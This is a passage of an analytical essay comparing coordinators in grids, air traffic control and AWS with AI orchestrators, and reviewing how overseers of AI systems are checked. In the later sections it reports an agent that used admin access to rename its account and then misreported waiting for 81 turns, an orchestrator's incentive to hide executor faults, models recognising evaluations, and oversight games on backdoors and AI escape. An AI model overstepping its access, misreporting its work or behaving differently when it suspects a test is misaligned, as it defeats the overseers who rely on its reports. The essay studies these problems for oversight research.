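AWS's customer support site had a smaller version of the same problem. It moved to another region as planned, and it was designed to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding properly. But the system still responded, with invalid answers, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate customers.

### Static stability

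Amazon's engineers divide each service into a data plane and a control plane. The data plane does the work that customers pay for, such as running a server. The control plane is a coordinator that creates, changes and places these resources. The engineers expect control planes to fail more often because they have more components, which are needed to make decisions, run long sequences of steps and keep several databases consistent. If every component works 99.9% of the time and a service needs all of its components, a data plane with 3 components works 99.7% of the time and a control plane with 20 works 98.0% of the time.

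Cloud engineers therefore aim for static stability, which means that the data plane keeps running in its last known state, without new decisions, when the control plane is down. This often requires spare capacity. Suppose a customer needs six servers and spreads them evenly over three zones. If one zone fails, four servers remain and the control plane has to start two more, quite possibly while it is impaired itself. With three servers in each zone, the customer pays for nine instead of six, but six remain after the failure and the control plane doesn't have to start any.

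In October 2025 this worked for servers that were already running. AWS says they stayed healthy throughout, although customers had trouble starting new ones for about 14 hours. Services that needed new servers had more serious problems. Amazon Redshift, a data analysis service, automatically replaces a server when its access credentials expire. It started replacements that could not finish, which left the affected clusters unusable, some until the following morning. Part of Amazon's Lambda service lost servers after the false health checks and could not replace them.

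The four hours of flight data in Britain served a similar purpose, but stored plans go out of date as aircraft change speed and route. NERL estimates that its staff could keep up with the changes by hand for only about two hours before it had to restrict traffic.

Static stability suits subsystems whose last settings remain safe for a while. In Spain, the last settings did not remain safe as the voltage climbed. Plants with a fixed power factor kept their settings, and the reactors that operators had disconnected stayed disconnected. Subsystems in such conditions need local controllers that respond automatically, as governors do to changes in frequency. The expert panel recommends this kind of control, with generators that regulate voltage continuously and reactors that switch automatically.

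### The four cases compared

| Case | What the coordinator could not detect | Did the backup fail with it? | What the local parts did alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Lost lines, and the loss of its own alarms | Yes, after 13 minutes | Relays protected single lines and spread the cascade |
| Iberia, 2025 | The shortfall in reactive power, and most rooftop solar | Load shedding worked, but against a different danger | Plants disconnected and raised the voltage further |
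| UK air traffic, 2023 | That one plan had confused two places with the same code | Yes, within about 20 seconds | Controllers worked safely from stored data, with far fewer flights |
| AWS, 2025 | That its newest plan was no longer in force | Yes, none of the three Enactors could make repairs | Running servers continued, but new ones could not start |

Sceptics are right that a coordinator's summary can leave out the facts that matter. In all four cases the missing fact was small, such as the status of a line or the age of a plan. The coordinators could have avoided these failures without a complete model of their subsystems, which counts against the stronger claim that a coordinator must become as complicated as everything below it.

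Whether a failure stayed contained depended mostly on how the local parts behaved without instructions from the coordinator. Air traffic controllers and servers that were already running had a safe way to continue. Relays and power plants also acted without the coordinator, but each protected itself in ways that harmed the others. Giving subsystems more independence would therefore have helped in some of these cases and done harm in others.

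### What accident reports leave out

All four cases are failures, and investigators rarely write reports when a coordinator works. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when a problem affects customers broadly and significantly.

Comparisons based on investigations of large failures can be misleading. In one hypothetical country, a national coordinator fails once every 20 years and every town loses power for 10 hours, an average of half an hour per town per year. In a second country, each town runs its own grid, which fails twice a year for an hour, at different times from the others. People in the second country lose power for four times as long, but only the first country has national blackouts to investigate.

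NERL's system had processed more than 15 million flight plans before this combination of circumstances arose. It entered service in 2018, so if this six-hour stoppage was its only long one in about five years, it was down for roughly 0.01% of that time. The Iberian blackout was the most severe in Europe in over 20 years. For a household that lost power for 16 hours, the outage amounted to about 0.009% of 20 years.

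Rarity doesn't excuse the errors. In the British case, NERL's design document had already specified that the software must cope with duplicate waypoint names, but the programmers missed the requirement. A test written from that document could have caught the omission. NERL and its supplier say that testing could not reasonably have revealed the fault, and random testing would indeed take 41 years to cover 15 million flight plans at 1,000 a day.

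The figures also don't show how well these systems would work without a coordinator, because there are no equivalent systems without one for comparison. Near misses and blackouts together would be better evidence than blackouts alone. EPRI notes that before April 2025, generators in Spain had frequently disconnected because of high voltage during otherwise normal operation. The expert panel now wants grid operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection of this kind, even when the grid recovers.

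## What experiments with AI orchestrators show

Researchers who study AI orchestrators can run the same task many times, change how the team is organised or damage a single message, and compare the results. Nobody can do the same with a real blackout, for example by rerunning it without the coordinator. The AI experiments are fairly informative about when an orchestrator helps to finish a task, but much less informative about whether it detects harmful work.

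### How an orchestrator works

The orchestrator is usually an ordinary language model with written instructions. It directs other models, often called executors, which return their results in ordinary text. Each executor may have its own tools, such as a web browser or a calculator.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, document a run that begins with an audio message from a finance worker.

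1. The orchestrator can't plan much yet, so it creates a single task. An executor transcribes the message, which asks what share of a company's wholesale distribution was in Europe on 31 March 2018 and names a folder of files.
2. The orchestrator revises its plan and adds two tasks, finding the files and calculating the share. A second executor reports that the folder contains a spreadsheet and a PDF.
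3. The orchestrator assigns the spreadsheet to one executor and the PDF to another, and they work at the same time.
4. It reads both reports and condenses them into one line: Europe has 4,928 out of a total of 12,226, and the PDF defines the business segments.
5. Another executor does the division and gets 40.31%.
6. The orchestrator sends the results to a last executor, which combines them into an answer.

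After each report, the orchestrator stops planning and audits the work. It marks the task complete, orders a retry, asks for a better version or records a failure. It then writes a short summary on a shared task board, and plans the next step from these summaries instead of the full reports. Like automatic generation control (AGC) on a power grid, it bases its decisions on a small part of the information its subsystems produce.

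### Gains and costs

Zhu and colleagues compare orchestrators only with each other. Anthropic compared one with a single model working alone in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). The orchestrator, Claude Opus 4, planned how to research a question and started several copies of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, to search in parallel. It then read their findings, decided whether to search further and combined the results. On Anthropic's own research test, this system scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone.

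Anthropic reports that teams of this kind use about 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about 4 times as many. On a separate test of web research, the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in results. So some of the team's gain probably came from processing more text rather than from good coordination.

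The benefit also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a study from Google, compared 180 configurations. According to the summary in *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026), teams did up to 80.9% better than a single agent on tasks that split into parallel parts, but 39–70% worse on tasks that need a long chain of reasoning. Simon's idea of near-decomposability would predict this. Parallel searches barely affect each other, but each step in a chain of reasoning depends on the previous ones, and each handover can lose information.

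### What an orchestrator lacks

Engineered coordinators usually contain a model of the system they control, even if only an estimate of how strongly an area responds to a change in frequency. An orchestrator typically has only a written description of what each executor can do, with no estimate of how often each one is wrong or how an error in one part would affect the rest. If the spreadsheet reader had swapped two digits and reported 4,298 for Europe, the PDF could not have exposed the error, because it only defined the segments.

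Engineers also can't prove much about an orchestrator's decisions, because they have no list of its possible states to check. One instruction in Zhu and colleagues' system, that a task may start only when every task it depends on is complete, does resemble a rule for a supervisor. A model can fail to follow an instruction, but a few lines of ordinary code could enforce this one. Engineers could then prove that no task starts before its listed dependencies are complete, but not that the orchestrator listed the right ones.

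An orchestrator has no fixed ranking either. NASA's Moral Compass always makes the same choice from the same ratings, but a language model may choose a different executor if it faces the same situation twice. Zhu and colleagues measure this uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the orchestrator picks executor *i*. With seven executors, H is 0 if the choice is certain and about 2.8 bits if all seven are equally likely. Across the models they tested, 67.7% of first choices went to one executor and 30.0% to another, which is about 1 bit. By the sixth step, the three most popular executors received only 21.6%, 20.0% and 17.6%. Some of that spread is harmless, because different tasks need different executors by then.

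### Who causes the failures

In a preliminary study, Zhu and colleagues attributed 67.6% of failures to the orchestrator and 32.4% to executors. GPT-4o directed four systems built for online research, programming, web browsing and document retrieval. People classified each failure as either an orchestrator's error in planning or assigning work, or an executor's error in using a tool. The orchestrator's share was largest in document retrieval, at 79.0%. These figures don't come from the researchers' main benchmark, which has 679 tasks and seven executors.

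I would not put much weight on the exact split. The paper doesn't report how many failures there were, how many people labelled them or how often the labellers agreed. The labels also assign each failure to one side, even when both contributed. If an executor reports a wrong date and the orchestrator bases a bad plan on it, the failure could be assigned to either. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that orchestrators absorb some of the executors' errors, and that this extra load partly explains the orchestrators' higher failure rate.

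One of the paper's own experiments supports this. Replacing the executors' reports with clean, correct evidence reduced the initial swing in the orchestrator's uncertainty from 3.16 to 0.49 on the paper's scale. Much of the orchestrator's difficulty therefore came from the quality of the reports.

Labels can also miss the cause of a failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of failed runs that included 58 from Magentic-One, an orchestrator system from Microsoft. The model provider's content filter had crashed the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding script then printed a final answer that no model had produced. The people who labelled the collection had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those 25 failures.

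The executors were old as well. GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-4o, from May 2024, served as executors in both the preliminary study and the main benchmark. Better executors would account for a smaller share of fatal errors even if orchestrators stayed the same. If executors made half as many fatal errors, their share would fall from 32% to about 19%.

### Why strong reasoners can orchestrate poorly

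In the main benchmark, an orchestrator could take up to 20 steps per task. Each task had several checkpoints, such as the name of a film's director, and counted as a success only if all of them matched. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most tasks, at 44.1%. GPT-5 completed 11.7% and DeepSeek-R1 7.4%, although both are strong at problems they solve alone.

Zhu and colleagues call this the "reasoning trap". A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate text before it decides. In an orchestrator, this text competes for attention with the request, the instructions and the reports from several executors.

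They tested the explanation by varying how much each model reasoned. GPT-5 used about 69% fewer tokens on its low reasoning setting than on its high one, and got 30.2% of steps right instead of 25.1%. Qwen3-Max also improved without reasoning, reaching 41.3%.

This is a fair test because only the amount of reasoning changed, but that amount explains only part of the gap. Even on its low setting, GPT-5 got fewer steps right than the older GPT-4.1, which got 36.6% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful orchestrator, is also a reasoning model.

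The instructions may also have put careful models at a disadvantage. The orchestrator was told to treat files and data as ground truth, and was also told, "Do not create verification tasks unless a clear error signal exists." A model that used its steps to double-check might score worse under these rules and still be the better overseer.

Zhu and colleagues also fitted a curve to the orchestrator's uncertainty at step *t*:

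H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

The sine term is an oscillation that dies away as the task becomes clearer. The logarithm grows as text accumulates, so a low β should mean that a model handles a long history well. A close fit is weak evidence because the curve has six adjustable numbers and the main analysis covers only six steps. In a more informative 12-step test, the orchestrators succeeded less often when their uncertainty was higher (a correlation of −0.73).

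### Supervisors in debating teams

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs that lasted more than one round. A moderator or hierarchy failed in 1,379 of them (42.9%).

Most traces had several labels, so that figure is not the share of failures that moderators caused. Persistent wrong framing appeared in 62.1% of traces and premature consensus in 59.6%. A language model assigned the labels. In a check on 200 traces, its detailed labels matched human ones fairly well, with a score of 0.84 out of 1.

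Most of these teams debated a question instead of dividing up a task. Typically, three to seven models answered independently, then read each other's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. In the standard version, a moderator picked the final answer if the models still disagreed. In the hierarchical version, a supervisor also asked questions and gave guidance during the debate.

Pitre and colleagues compared teams of models that answered the same questions and differed in only one respect. Adding a supervisor made the answers swing back and forth less but didn't reduce the overall failure rate. Letting the models look up evidence cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. Enlarging the team from three models to seven made no significant difference.

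Moderator failures were also much rarer in successful debates (12.0%) than in failed debates from the same sets of questions (42.5%). The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the model that labelled the successful debates did not know their outcome, while the labelling of failed debates started from the fact that they had failed.

### How far a central agent contains errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, the Google study of 180 configurations, found that errors multiplied by 17.2 with uncoordinated agents and by 4.4 with central coordination. He and Yu cite these results, saying that uncoordinated agents can multiply errors by up to 17, but mistakenly credit them to Cemri and colleagues, who classified the failures in more than 1,600 runs.

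*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the same figures and offers a simple model of why a central agent helps. Suppose that each of *n* agents gets its part wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that one uncorrected error spoils the result. The team then fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If five agents each fail 5% of the time, the team fails in 22.6% of cases, 4.5 times as often as a single agent. If a central agent checks their work and catches three-quarters of the errors, the team fails in 6.1% of cases, 1.2 times as often as a single agent.

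In this model the factor cannot exceed the number of agents, so a factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents. If errors are rare, the central agent would have to catch about 74% of them to reduce the factor from 17.2 to 4.4.

The 17-fold figure almost certainly counts something finer than failed tasks, such as individual mistakes in the work. The Google study defines its task-level factor as the team's error rate divided by a single agent's error rate. Since no team can fail more than 100% of the time, that ratio can reach 17.2 only where a single agent fails less than 6% of the time. But single agents in this study failed more often than that on some tasks, because a team can score 80.9% higher than a single agent only if the single agent scores 55% or less. The lower figure, 4.4, still means that a team with a central agent made more errors than one agent alone.

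### Lost and damaged messages

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a fault-injection study, seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers carried out more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and programming, and deliberately dropped, delayed or altered messages between agents. Flat teams still completed 53.0% of the tasks, while hierarchies completed 3.2% and sequential teams 3.3%.

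The names of the teams are misleading, because the experiment compares one team that has a backup copy of the worker's evidence with two teams that don't. In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence passes through a verifier to a final decision-maker. The "flat" team is the same chain, except that a copy of the worker's evidence also goes straight to the decision-maker, and the fault never affects this copy. The "hierarchy" has one supervisor and one worker, with no second route for the evidence.

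The table shows the success rates when one message disappeared during website administration, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model.

| Lost message | Sequential | Hierarchy | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an action | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Observation from a tool | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| Evidence for the final decision | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |

The hierarchy handled faults about as well as the other teams, except when the fault affected the one message that only the flat team had a copy of. When an observation was lost, the worker could often look again. In 82 of 110 such runs without the extra line, the team later received a new copy of the data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs, in which no new copy arrived, all failed.

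Changing the language model recovered at most 4.5% of failures, while adding the second line recovered 19.3–27.0%. The safeguards Zhou and colleagues tested stopped working when the same fault reached every available copy (a common-cause failure).

In an earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025), Jen-tse Huang and colleagues made one agent unreliable, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into what it wrote. The hierarchy lost less performance than the other structures. But its two workers could also talk to each other, so a sound worker could correct a faulty one. The hierarchy in Zhou and colleagues' experiment had no agent that could do this.

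*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes another experiment, MAS-FIRE, which introduced artificial faults into three kinds of team. Teams with feedback loops neutralised more than 40% of the faults that harmed a linear chain.

| Study | Faults | What did better | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* | The agents' own errors | A central agent, compared with independent agents | Someone reads all the results |
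| Huang and colleagues | One unreliable agent | A hierarchy with two workers | The workers can correct each other |
| MAS-FIRE | Various artificial faults | Feedback loops | A later step can repair an earlier one |
| Zhou and colleagues | Lost, late or altered messages | A chain with an extra line | A copy of the evidence survives |

These results are compatible because a team tolerates a fault if the correct information can still reach whoever makes the decision, and a hierarchy may or may not allow this. An obvious next experiment would give the supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' experiment a second worker or a second line of communication.

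### Tiered oversight in medicine

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, tested a hierarchy designed mainly for safety. It imitates a hospital, where a nurse, a physician and a specialist may each review a case. The system assigns language models to three tiers, routes each case by complexity and risk, and escalates it if a lower tier reports uncertainty or danger. Higher tiers can correct lower tiers' judgements.

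The system beat single models and other teams on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks, by up to 8.2%. The adaptive tiers did over 3.2% better than a single fixed tier. In a small separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's accuracy in medical triage from 40% to 60%. This gain was larger than any from the tiers, although the tasks were different.

Removing the lowest tier did the most harm, and the system worked better when the stronger models were in the early tiers. This makes sense for cases that start in the lowest tier, because the higher tiers can't correct a case they never receive. Suppose the first tier escalates 80% of dangerous cases and the higher tiers recognise 90% of those they receive. Together they catch 72%. Improving the higher tiers to 99% raises this to 79%, but improving the first tier to 95% instead raises it to 85.5%.

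This is better evidence of oversight than a task-completion score, because the benchmarks test safety. But the higher tiers can examine the original case, so their review is closer to a second medical opinion. An orchestrator that works from summaries has less information than they do.

### Do orchestrators notice harmful work?

Most of the other results measure completed tasks or correct answers, and a team can succeed without noticing that anything went wrong. In the flat teams, the extra copy of the evidence could let the team succeed even if no agent realised that a message was missing. A model can also handle faults well and still fail at the task. GPT-5 scored 92.7 out of 100 for its responses to faults that Zhu and colleagues inserted, but completed few of the tasks.

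Those faults included network timeouts, which are easy to notice because they produce an error message. Gaps in a plausible report are harder to notice. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, every failure gave an immediate sign when the final evidence arrived late or not at all, but 76.2% gave none when only part of a message was missing. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that had lost three required pieces of evidence.

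Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and studied whether errors were detected. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents rarely acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Magentic-One's orchestrator often detected that it was in a loop. It then changed its next action but kept the false assumption that caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

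These figures make orchestrators look worse than they are. A run in which the orchestrator found and repaired its error would probably have succeeded, so it would not be among the 95 failures. The study is good evidence that noticing a problem is not enough, but it can't show how often orchestrators catch errors overall.

The runs also contained almost no harm to detect, since in 92 of them no action affected a shared or outside system. By contrast, Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An orchestrator that received only those reports would have seen a delay and missed the unauthorised account change.

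A program tested by He and Yu screens a model's requests to change cloud systems. In their benchmark, written policy rules blocked 93% of the unsafe requests and a consistency check rejected the other 7%, with a typical delay of 12.4 milliseconds. This is evidence that software can stop harmful commands, but the program was a separate protection layer, not an orchestrator, and its policy rules cover only harms that somebody has anticipated.

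Researchers could test oversight directly by hiding harmful work among ordinary reports and counting how much of it the orchestrator rejects. They should include orchestrators weaker than their executors, since most orchestrators in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark were newer than the models they directed. They should also count false alarms, because a company might soon switch off a check that blocks too much harmless work. Suppose 10 reports in 1,000 are harmful, and an orchestrator rejects 90% of those but also 5% of the harmless ones. It stops 9 harmful reports and about 50 harmless ones.

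## Who checks the coordinator

A company that doesn't trust its orchestrator to notice harmful work can put another model or a person above it, but then somebody has to check the new overseer. Economists found the same problem in firms, where owners rely on managers to watch foremen and on foremen to watch workers.

### What each level loses

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) defines control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If that fraction is 90% at every handover and nothing repairs the losses, about 66% (0.9⁴) of the original intentions survive four handovers. Each new level lets a firm employ more workers but lowers the share of their work that serves the owner's goals, so in Williamson's model a firm can profitably grow only to a certain size.

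Williamson took his evidence from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. A drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after 18 people had copied it in turn. The participants often believed they had left out nothing important.

A firm can have fewer levels if each manager supervises more people, but each subordinate then gets less attention. Instructions to 100 workers pass through two handovers if each manager has ten subordinates, and three if each has five. If the busier managers convey 85% of their intentions at each handover, 72% reaches the workers. The longer chain does better only if each of its handovers preserves at least 90%.

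Economists dispute how far this goes. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that the loss of control does not limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when their superiors are watching. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, reject that argument. They claim that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that its head no longer has enough information even to diagnose what is wrong. They support the claim with a simulation, which can show only what follows from its assumptions.

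The assumption that nothing systematically repairs information lost in relaying a message is doubtful for machines. A setpoint of 400 MW can pass through four computers unchanged. An orchestrator that rewrites its executors' reports is more like Bartlett's chain of retellings, although it can keep the originals for someone to consult.

A second reporting line can also help. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* compares this arrangement, a dual hierarchy, with other remedies in simulated organisations of 3 to 11 levels. If two lines each deliver 66% of a message and lose parts independently at random, about 88% arrives through at least one of them. If both lose the same parts, the second line adds nothing.

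### When the supervisor sides with the supervised

So far we have assumed that everyone in the chain is honest. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, considers a supervisor who could gain from a false report. In one of his examples, a worker makes parts, an engineer inspects a sample of them, and an owner sees only that the parts arrive.

If the worker and the engineer can't make private deals, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and safely tie the worker's pay to the engineer's reports. But if they can make deals and a bad report would cost the worker €100, the worker can offer the engineer €50 for a good one, leaving both better off. In Tirole's extreme case, where the owner observes nothing except delivery, the engineer becomes useless, so the owner would do better not to hire one.

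The payment need not be money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and were a poor source of information about their own shops. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model to collusion that begins earlier, when agents pay the supervisor not to look in the first place.

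Tirole's remedies make such deals harder or less worthwhile. An owner can rotate supervisors, because favours are easier to repay in a long relationship. The owner can also lower the stakes, which reduces what a worker would pay for a false report but also weakens the worker's incentive to do well. Impersonal rules limit the supervisor's discretion, so the supervisor has less to offer in a deal.

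An orchestrator might hide executors' faults even without a bribe. If developers train it to maximise the number of tasks its team completes, reporting a fault lowers its own score, so it has the same incentive as the executors to report no faults.

Adding more supervisors does not solve the problem if each can make a deal with the next. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, proves that honest checking then breaks down unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit. He assumes that monitors care only about money and sometimes miss wrongdoing even when they look.

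The reasoning takes three steps.

1. A monitor who catches a wrongdoer will sell silence unless the reward for speaking up is at least as large as the fine the wrongdoer would avoid.
2. That reward also makes it profitable to invent accusations, so a false accuser has to risk a fine. If the next monitor exposes half of all false accusations, the fine must be at least twice the reward.
3. The next monitor's reward must match this larger fine, or the next monitor will sell silence too.

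Under these numbers the reward doubles at each level, so if it starts at €100, the eleventh monitor has to receive €102,400. Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on some people who behave ethically without being paid to. An engineer can instead end the chain with a component that can't bargain, such as the independent protection layer in process plants, but this works only for dangers that the component can measure.

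### Planting faults

A monitor can fail without being dishonest, just by not checking. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) gives the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who pays Bob to compare the cash in the till with the bills every night. A bonus for finding a mismatch would lead Bob to report mismatches without counting, and a fixed wage would let him skip the work.

In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his pay.

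Suppose counting takes Bob effort worth €10, Ann takes money on one night in ten, and the till is otherwise correct. Under the formula in Rahman's model, she pays €100 for a correct report on those nights and €11.11 on the rest. If Bob counts, he earns an average of €20 a night, or €10 after subtracting his effort. If he always reports that the till is correct, he also averages €10 (0.9 × €11.11). With slightly higher payments, counting becomes the better choice.

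US security officials already test airport baggage inspectors by trying to smuggle weapons past them and by inserting images of bombs into their X-ray scans.

The test fails if the worker tells the monitor what to expect. Strulovici adds that a deal between the worker and the owner can also undermine it. Rahman's paper also requires that the monitor not instruct the workers, which matters especially for coordinators. An orchestrator that had to ask an executor to make a deliberate mistake would know about the mistake in advance, so testers have to alter the executor's work or its report without going through the orchestrator.

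### What a passed test proves

If a coordinator has an independent 10% chance of missing each fault, it will catch 30 planted faults in a row about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). A perfect score is therefore fairly strong evidence that it misses fewer than 10% of faults. But a coordinator that misses 1% of faults has a 74% chance of the same score, so a test with 30 faults is too small to show whether the miss rate is below 1%.

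| Miss rate to rule out | Planted faults it must catch, without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

(A coordinator with the stated miss rate would pass each test less than 5% of the time.)

The test must also include reports without faults, because a coordinator that rejects everything would catch every planted fault. Ann's scheme already accounts for this, since Bob loses his pay if he reports a mismatch on an ordinary night.

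All these figures depend on planted faults looking like real ones. Suppose a coordinator recognises 80% of planted faults as tests and catches all of those, but misses half of the faults it believes are real. It would then miss 10% of the planted faults and 50% of the real ones.

Current AI models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each family of closed models the newest release scored highest.

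In a separate experiment, every judge model rated transcripts of real use as more natural when a particular Claude model had written the replies. The writer's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings, so the researchers adjusted the main scores to reduce this effect.

The experiment shows that models can recognize tests when asked directly whether a transcript is one. During ordinary work, a model might not consider this, or might behave the same if it did. Some evidence suggests that models do raise the question unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's own report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later.

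A single wrong figure in a real batch of reports should be harder to recognise as a test than an entirely artificial evaluation. This is a reason to plant faults in live work rather than test the coordinator in a laboratory, provided someone removes each fault before it does damage.

### Chains of weaker overseers

Testing an overseer is harder when the system beneath it is more capable than the people running the test. Some AI companies hope to have a trusted model check a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate how often this would work.

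Researchers had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it. They tested many pairs of models and gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 1 game in 11, and one rated 800 points below wins about 1 in 101. They then fitted lines relating skill in each game to a model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between answers.

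The table gives the estimated success rate when the final system is 400 general points above the first overseer and the chain has the best number of links.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group by discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
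| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than it is, because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. The estimated rates generally fall further as the capability gap widens, and debate's levels off at around 50%.

Adding links to a chain of overseers can help because each overseer faces a smaller gap in ability, but every link has to succeed. Suppose that overseers have a 400-point advantage in a game against opponents of equal general ability, that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that the target's general ability is 800 points above the first overseer's.

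| Links | Success per link | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

After four links, the harm from extra handovers outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps, which is Williamson's trade-off again. If opponents have the advantage at equal ability, a single link is usually best.

In the games Mafia, Debate and Wargames, stronger models improved more as overseers than as opponents. In Backdoor Code, they improved more as opponents because they were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because they hid their backdoors better.

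These percentages are rough. Engels and colleagues played only single-link games and calculated the results for chains by assuming that the links don't affect each other and that the trends continue. The opponents were also following instructions to deceive, and the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. The study is better evidence that success depends heavily on the task than for any particular success rate, so a company can learn little from a good result in debate about whether its overseer can find a backdoor.

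### Two checkers, one mistake

A company could have two models check the same work and call a person when they disagree, instead of using a longer chain. This would miss any mistake that both models make.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. So when both models are wrong, disagreement gives a warning in only 40% of cases instead of 67%. On a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

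Models from the same company shared more errors, so buying from two suppliers helps, but only partly. More accurate models made more similar mistakes even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as capability rises, and that question difficulty explains little of the trend. It warns that models may increasingly miss the same problems just as people begin to rely on them to check each other.

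A baseline that assumes models choose wrong answers at random sets expected agreement too low, since almost any model is prone to give some of the same wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses other models' errors on the same question to estimate how much a given pair should agree. This is a better way to tell whether two models are unusually similar. The reason they agree matters less for oversight, because a wrong answer that every model is prone to give will get past every checker.

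Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models' answers. The grading models overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they sometimes marked correct answers wrong. A weak overseer would therefore miss errors and also flag good work as wrong.

### The person at the top

People can catch mistakes that models share, but a person supervising a coordinator rarely sees the subsystems directly. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, called this arrangement supervisory control. The person plans the work, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result, while the computer runs the process.

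Research on robots offers a simple estimate of how many systems one person can supervise. If a system can work for a time *N* without attention and then needs attention for a time *I*, one person can handle about

*N*/*I* + 1

systems. An orchestrator that runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of checking would allow one person to supervise five. If the person reads a one-minute summary instead of the full record, the figure rises to 21. The person hasn't become better at oversight, though, and will approve a summary that leaves out a patient's allergy 21 times as calmly as a doctor with one record to read.

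The estimate also assumes that the systems need help one at a time. In practice, several may need it at once and have to wait. In a 2007 simulation by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, naval personnel redirecting missiles in flight coped with up to 12 but did worse with 16. The number would differ for other tasks, since choosing a new target for a missile is much simpler than deciding what to do about an orchestrator's questionable plan.

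Alarms are supposed to direct attention to the systems that need it, but one serious failure can set off alarms in everything connected to it. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. Under a common industry guideline, more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes is a flood for one operator. The operators in Ohio in 2003 had the opposite problem, because their alarms had stopped without warning. Software can group related alarms and show only the likely cause, but the operator depends on the software to identify that cause correctly.

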